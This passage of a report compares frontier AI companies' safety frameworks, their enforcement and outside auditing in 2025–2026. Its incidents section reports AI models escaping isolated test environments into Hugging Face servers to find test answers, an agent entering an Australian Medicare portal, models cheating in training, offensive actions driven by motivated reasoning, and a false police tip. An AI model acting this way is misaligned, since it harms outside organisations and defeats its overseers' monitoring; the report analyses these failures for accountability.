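| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls it will examine, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The date for the board committee is only a target. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one, while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. On 6 December, the first deadline was 25 days away, so it was too early to say whether any company had kept these promises.

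### Would the Accord pass the same test?

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the 2023 commitments: promises should be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public checking. The Accord does best on precision because of its December deadlines. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a yes-or-no question, like the study's indicators, but it was built into the Accord from the start.

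The Accord is much less clear about what the auditor should look for. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to block half of all dangerous requests about chemical weapons, and it does, the control works as intended even though the model still answers the other half. The minimum standards due in January could solve this problem, but each company writes its own. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), an account of the December meeting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor still lack a full definition.

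The Accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did. In 2023 the White House asked Palantir to protect the weights of frontier models, which Palantir did not develop. All six signatories of the Accord train models, although Nvidia's main business is chips. But all six have the same duties, even though an independent board committee may have less influence at Meta, where Zuckerberg is both chief executive and board chair, than at a company that separates the two jobs. In its 2024 commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, the White House gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

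The Accord is weakest on public checking. The internal team and the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The Accord therefore requires less public reporting than the 2023 commitments, which included a promise to report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Outsiders may learn that a company has hired an auditor but never learn that the auditor found serious problems.

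The signatories could fix much of this themselves. Wang and colleagues praise a page on Anthropic's website that lists the company's commitments and what it has done about each one. Other companies could publish similar pages without waiting for a new agreement. Outsiders would still need to check these pages, because companies can judge their own compliance too generously. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing documents about its models fulfilled its promise to share information about risks, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was already public.

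Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it. For the Accord, that report would be due on 29 March 2027, after the December deadlines.

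## How do companies' written safety rules differ?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide most of what went into its safety framework. By 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Most of the frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. They differ on which abilities count, how good the safeguards must be, and whether the company has to stop if it doesn't have them.

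### The parts of a safety framework

A company's safety framework starts with a list of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three risks qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately, for further study. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks.

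Companies that worry about the same danger can set their capability thresholds in quite different places. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research is met if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's is met if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. (Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.) A company whose rate of progress tripled could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below this part of OpenAI's. Either threshold can also be met regardless of speed, OpenAI's by a superhuman AI researcher and Anthropic's by AI that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost.

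Companies then need tests to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI combines evaluations quick enough for frequent releases with slower, deeper studies. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Its staff now argue from all the available evidence, which lets them use better tests as they appear, but an outsider cannot say in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold.

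Safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights, limits on what users can get the model to do, and evidence that the model will not cause harm of its own accord. Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

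Senior managers usually make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

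Frameworks also cover what the company will publish. Anthropic promises a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and must disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text. OpenAI publishes its findings when it releases a frontier model. Anthropic's schedule can alert the public to risks from models used only inside the company, while a report tied to a release may come too late to do so.

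Finally, the company can change the document. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a log of them. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, which mostly dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The next month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

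A company may have more than one set of safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements and uses different definitions from OpenAI's voluntary framework. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents, so someone who reads only a company's voluntary framework can miss some of its obligations.

### Five companies side by side

| Company and text | Severe risks covered | When the company must hold back or stop | Who is responsible |
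|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Delays a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures it has yet to match | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No release at the "High" level without adequate safeguards; no further development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
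| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, misaligned AI and automated research | No broad release until it has approved a safety case | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No release at "High" and no further development at "Critical", unless safeguards reduce the risk | A leadership team |
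| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Releases a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | A designated "risk owner" for each risk |

Anthropic's website still listed the July text as current in December 2026. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 texts, and Meta's promise to stop may have weakened since then. In July 2026, expert reviewers found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

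xAI's rule is the easiest to check because it contains a number. But it measures how often the model refuses, which is different from how much harm its answers could do. It could also permit a model that gives way to persistence. If each rephrased request had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a comparable framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that a developer should not accept.

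### One test result under three frameworks

Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to volunteers with biology degrees but no weapons experience. The volunteers produce workable plans for a known biological weapon far more often than a control group without the model. The model cannot help experts invent a new weapon.

At OpenAI, this result would probably put the model at the High level, which covers meaningful help to "novice" actors with a basic technical background. OpenAI would have to meet its High standard for protection against theft during development and for safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI defines help relative to the tools of 2021, so a control group using the chatbots of 2026 would do better than one limited to 2021 tools, making the new model look less dangerous than it should under OpenAI's definition.

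The OpenAI text clearly forbids releasing this model without safeguards but is less clear about how well they must work. The company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that its safeguards sections generally do not specify a level of assurance. Two teams could apply the same rule to a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests and disagree about whether it is enough.

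Anthropic's lower biological threshold is similar, covering models that can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic would have to give any such model at least its existing "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users exempt from this screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security controls.

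Releasing the model without these protections would break Anthropic's policy, but if attackers kept bypassing them, the policy would not automatically require the company to delay or withdraw the model. Anthropic recommends that AI companies make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will. Its firm promises to delay apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. A dangerous result in biology would not trigger them, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

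Google DeepMind might need more information before deciding whether the model had crossed its threshold. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model crossed the threshold if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The volunteers' results show that the model helps, but the company would still have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon and how much damage they might do. If it decided that the model had crossed the threshold, a body inside the company would have to approve a safety case before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

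Companies also differ in the security they require. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. In May 2025, Anthropic instead excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees would be able to steal it. Both positions are reasonable, but Anthropic's standard only partly covers the risk of theft by employees, which Google DeepMind's includes.

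The difference is much larger if the model can also help experts create a dangerous new pathogen. On paper, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard, while Anthropic could continue. Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but its own plan does not promise that level.

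### How SaferAI scored the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Each of the 780 judgements came with a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

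The study also reports a "peer ceiling", the overall score a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 40%, but the peer ceiling is 70%. Across the real criteria, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score.

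| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who is in charge, who checks them and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

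The gap is widest in governance, which is surprising because governance needs the least new science. Other industries have appointed risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most also left themselves discretion over important actions, for example by saying they "may consider" a pause. In the biological example, too, the companies had to decide for themselves what was sufficient.

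The scores depend on criteria that SaferAI had a large part in choosing. These criteria adapt a risk-management framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. Other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues do publish their reasoning for every score, so a company can identify and contest any judgement it thinks is unfair.

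SaferAI rewards companies for stating numerical limits and describing safeguards in advance, but a precise figure could imply that a company knows more than it does. Airlines can estimate risks from decades of accidents, while nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological weapons. Anthropic now rejects detailed lists of future safeguards as "overly rigid". That would justify changing a list when the evidence changes, but it is a weaker reason for having no limit at all, because without one a company can decide after seeing the test results that the risk was acceptable.

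The study measures written promises, so a company that writes little but acts carefully would score badly. The peer ceiling shows that companies can write better frameworks with existing ideas, but not that one company could carry out all the best practices together. The scores cover the 2025 texts, not Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite or Google DeepMind's April 2026 update.

### The AI Safety Index

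A more recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than companies' written rules. With the help of an independent panel of technical and governance experts, the Institute graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance, transparency and risk assessment. The Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the Index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies.

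The Index uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. On the usual scale a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by only 0.02, yet it got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower.

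Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, ranked between them. xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France each received an F.

Anthropic came first in both comparisons, but their agreement is only modest evidence of its lead, because both count written frameworks and both come from organisations that want companies to accept tighter controls. The Index is also a poor guide to whether a particular model is safe, because a company can raise its grade by publishing more about its governance without changing the model.

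### Does variety help companies learn?

Nobody yet knows the best way to manage these risks, so there is a case for letting companies try different rules and learn from experience, as Anthropic has. The company originally reassessed its models every three months, but found that this made teams rush evaluations when they could have been doing fuller tests and improving their methods. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, after finding that such specific methods could quickly become outdated.

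Companies also learn from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI would have had fewer ideas to borrow if all three companies had started from the same template.

The SaferAI scores suggest that this borrowing is slow or selective. Together, the practices that companies had developed were worth 54%, but the typical company had adopted only a third of that. The two examples of borrowing that OpenAI acknowledges concern how to organise reports and choose risks. Copying another company's promise to stop work would be a much greater sacrifice, and competition gives companies a reason not to do it.

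Companies also measure different things, which makes it hard to learn which rules work. They cannot count the biological attacks that their safeguards prevented, so they rely on indirect evidence such as test results and failed attempts to get round a filter. If one company compares its model with the tools available in 2021 and another uses those available in 2026, no one can tell from their results which model is more dangerous.

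Some changes may not reflect learning. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change made the rules better or worse without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's log is therefore useful even to readers who disagree with a change.

Companies could keep most of the benefits of variety while agreeing on a few common measurements. They could use the same baseline when testing how much a model helps with biological tasks, report how often attackers defeat their safeguards, and explain every change to a threshold, while choosing their own safeguards. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations to the industry. It warns that developers may have very different views of good risk management, and concludes that third parties should probably decide whether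 each developer's safety argument is adequate.

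## How differently do companies enforce their own rules?

A safety rule places little burden on an AI developer until it would delay a release or stop a training run. Several developers reached that point in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic rewrote its rule, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

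In September 2023, Anthropic wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024, the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

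Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but now says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on what rivals are doing. GovAI called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

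Anthropic also said that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The highest levels of security were also a problem. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, considers it "currently not possible" to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber attackers.

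People who had relied on the old policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding on the company. A board member defended choosing the more flexible approach over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

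### Was it an honest correction?

Companies need to be able to revise their rules to correct early mistakes, and Anthropic can fairly claim that it was doing so. It published the new text and its reasons before any of its models reached the higher levels. It had also followed the old rule when that took real work. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it says it took this precaution whenever it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It chose not to keep the old promise in name only, which it could have done by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that any company could meet them.

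But poor tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, not to drop the pause, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to wait. The case for dropping it rests on competition and on the security problem, since a company that promises to wait for safeguards no company can build alone could wait indefinitely. Both arguments are about the drawbacks of keeping the promise. They may be correct, because the public could be worse off if careful developers fell behind careless ones, but in February 2026 that outcome was only Anthropic's forecast.

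Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, identifies a different problem with it in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities its thresholds covered. Crossing a threshold could have forced an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but his account suggests that a strict rule can distort the tests a company runs on its own models. Softening the rule would reduce that pressure, but so would having someone else run the tests.

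### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own rules under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the clause's four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI does not say more protective than what, but it presumably means the rival's safeguards.

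Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose filter stops 60%. OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 61% and still meet the last condition. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent such a large drop. The requirement to announce the change is more useful to outsiders, because they can check whether OpenAI has met it.

The two companies' rules differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is usually the case in a race. OpenAI's rules are then stricter, because its safeguards stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that all its close rivals are being careful, so without such evidence it is free to continue.

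### Late reports and narrow readings

A system card is most useful on the day a company releases a model, before many people depend on it. Under Anthropic's policy, each new release normally comes with a system card. Other companies have been less consistent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. These well-known cases are not a full record, so they cannot show which company is late most often.

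Companies can also publish a report and still disagree with critics about what their rules required. Gallagher describes three such disputes, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and wants stronger rules.

Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. That is conjecture, since a model can also score higher by reasoning for longer. But the framework's wording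 covers a large improvement whatever its cause, and users had the improved system for that week without a new published evaluation.

OpenAI's dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first the company rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards against misaligned behaviour applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its own reading it could not reliably tell when the rule applied. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

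xAI had the clearest rule and the clearest departure from it. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. An exception written into the framework beforehand would have been easier to accept as a correction, since the company had a week earlier chosen both the test and the limit.

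xAI's departure was easy to see because its rule contained a number. A company that had promised only "acceptable" honesty could have released the same model without anyone being able to show a breach. Counts of broken promises are therefore unfair to companies that make precise ones.

### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems without permission. Most of these cases happened while the companies or their partners were testing how well the models could hack.

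| Case | Event | Company noticed | Affected organisation told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | 30 July |
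| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 6 August |

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

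OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it was much slower to act on earlier signs. It received a security alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident publicly the next day. One of its teams had already seen unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing.

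OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The Medicare case went differently. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for public tip-offs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

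*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent its warning. His government was also slow. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and his own office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI is first known to have recorded the breach 54 days after it happened. It told Australia 29 days later, and Australia told the public 14 days after that, 97 days after the breach. The size of the search may excuse much of the 54-day delay, but it does not explain the 29-day delay, because OpenAI had already found the incident.

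OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six that had affected three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a test environment run by Irregular, an outside partner, was connected by mistake. Anthropic found the cases within a day of starting its review and published them six days later. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that later found a fourth incident.

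Anthropic's explanation of the incidents became less favourable to its models over time. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). By the end of August it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that one model still took offensive actions after researchers made it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The company deserves credit for publishing evidence against its first account, but the change is a reason to treat any company's first account with caution.

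Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, and on 9 October the company reported further unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Meta's case is the hardest to compare because Mascellino mentions its disclosure without dating the event or saying what the company did next. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases to a misconfigured environment managed by Irregular. That explanation does not match OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, so the summary is weak evidence about Meta as well.

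### Why disclosure can make a company look worse

Anthropic found problems in about one run in 23,500. A company with the same rate of problems would have about a 4% chance of finding any if it checked 1,000 runs at random, and about a 35% chance if it checked 10,000. A company that checked few runs could therefore truthfully report finding none.

Google, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but Mascellino does not list them among the signatories that disclosed such incidents. They may have had none, searched less thoroughly or kept quiet. It is impossible to tell which from the number of incidents disclosed. It would be fairer to ask each company how many runs it checked, how it chose them and how soon it told the people affected.

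### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced the largest pause. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and withdrew the main model involved from research use. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

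OpenAI also paused because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own rule even when doing so sets back its work. OpenAI reported serious delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored.

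The pause was only partial, however, and OpenAI decided what it covered and when it should end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time.

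OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later required frontier training to run without live internet access. The second pause suggests that the first repairs were incomplete, but also that the company had become more willing to pause.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the October report, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

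Anthropic had also interrupted work before the incidents became known. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures did not cover the evaluations run by outside partners, where the July incidents occurred.

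OpenAI's larger pause does not prove that it enforces its rules more strictly than Anthropic does. OpenAI had more to repair because its models had broken out of isolation, while Anthropic's had used a connection that people had left open. OpenAI also had a model that might have reached the company's highest threshold.

### Why do companies behave differently?

The best evidence concerns who can stop work. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about important signs that another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic had a similar weakness in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct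 automated warnings.

There is less evidence about who can stop a release. At both companies, the executives who make the final decision must also consider revenue and rivals. This pressure plausibly affects close calls, but the nearest thing to direct evidence is Karnofsky's account, and he denies that it led to unreasonable decisions.

The effects of corporate form are less clear. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite having its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee after the Hugging Face incident, but it has not shown that the committee changed any decision. Companies without such bodies might have behaved worse, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

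Some writers think money matters more than any of these arrangements. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies "can and will easily" discard safety frameworks that become inconvenient. Anthropic's change in February fits this prediction, but OpenAI's expensive pause in August is evidence against it.

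Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason, which is good evidence that its leaders had it in mind. But OpenAI faced much the same competitors in August and stopped some of its training anyway, so Thomas (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, that competition left Anthropic no choice. By August, OpenAI had a public incident to answer for and state officials were asking questions. These pressures may plausibly have given it more reason to pause than to continue, though this is unproven.

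Staff may also influence what their employers do. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a 2026 letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Axios reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others in senior safety or alignment roles had recently left by mid-August. The departures alone do not show whether people left in protest, and neither the letter nor the departures can be tied to a particular decision to stop or continue.

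Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing companies, because there are too few of them and they differ in too many ways. Comparing two decisions by the same company is more informative. OpenAI told Hugging Face within two days of its security alert but took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. OpenAI's ownership and main competitors were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Hugging Face had suffered the more serious intrusion and had already announced it publicly, either of which could have made OpenAI move faster. A fixed deadline for notifying affected organisations would have applied equally to both cases.

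## Can outside auditors make up for weak self-enforcement?

Outside assessors can find problems that an AI developer missed and tell the public when the developer's own report is too favourable, but they cannot stop a release. In late 2026, developers also decided which assessors to admit, what those assessors could see and, within limits, what they could publish.

Preparing for an outside assessor can itself help a company find problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's July search for models that had entered outside systems missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic might have found it anyway, since a later search of 481 million records found the same four incidents, but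 the company widened its search only after the work for METR had exposed the gap.

### What an assessor needs

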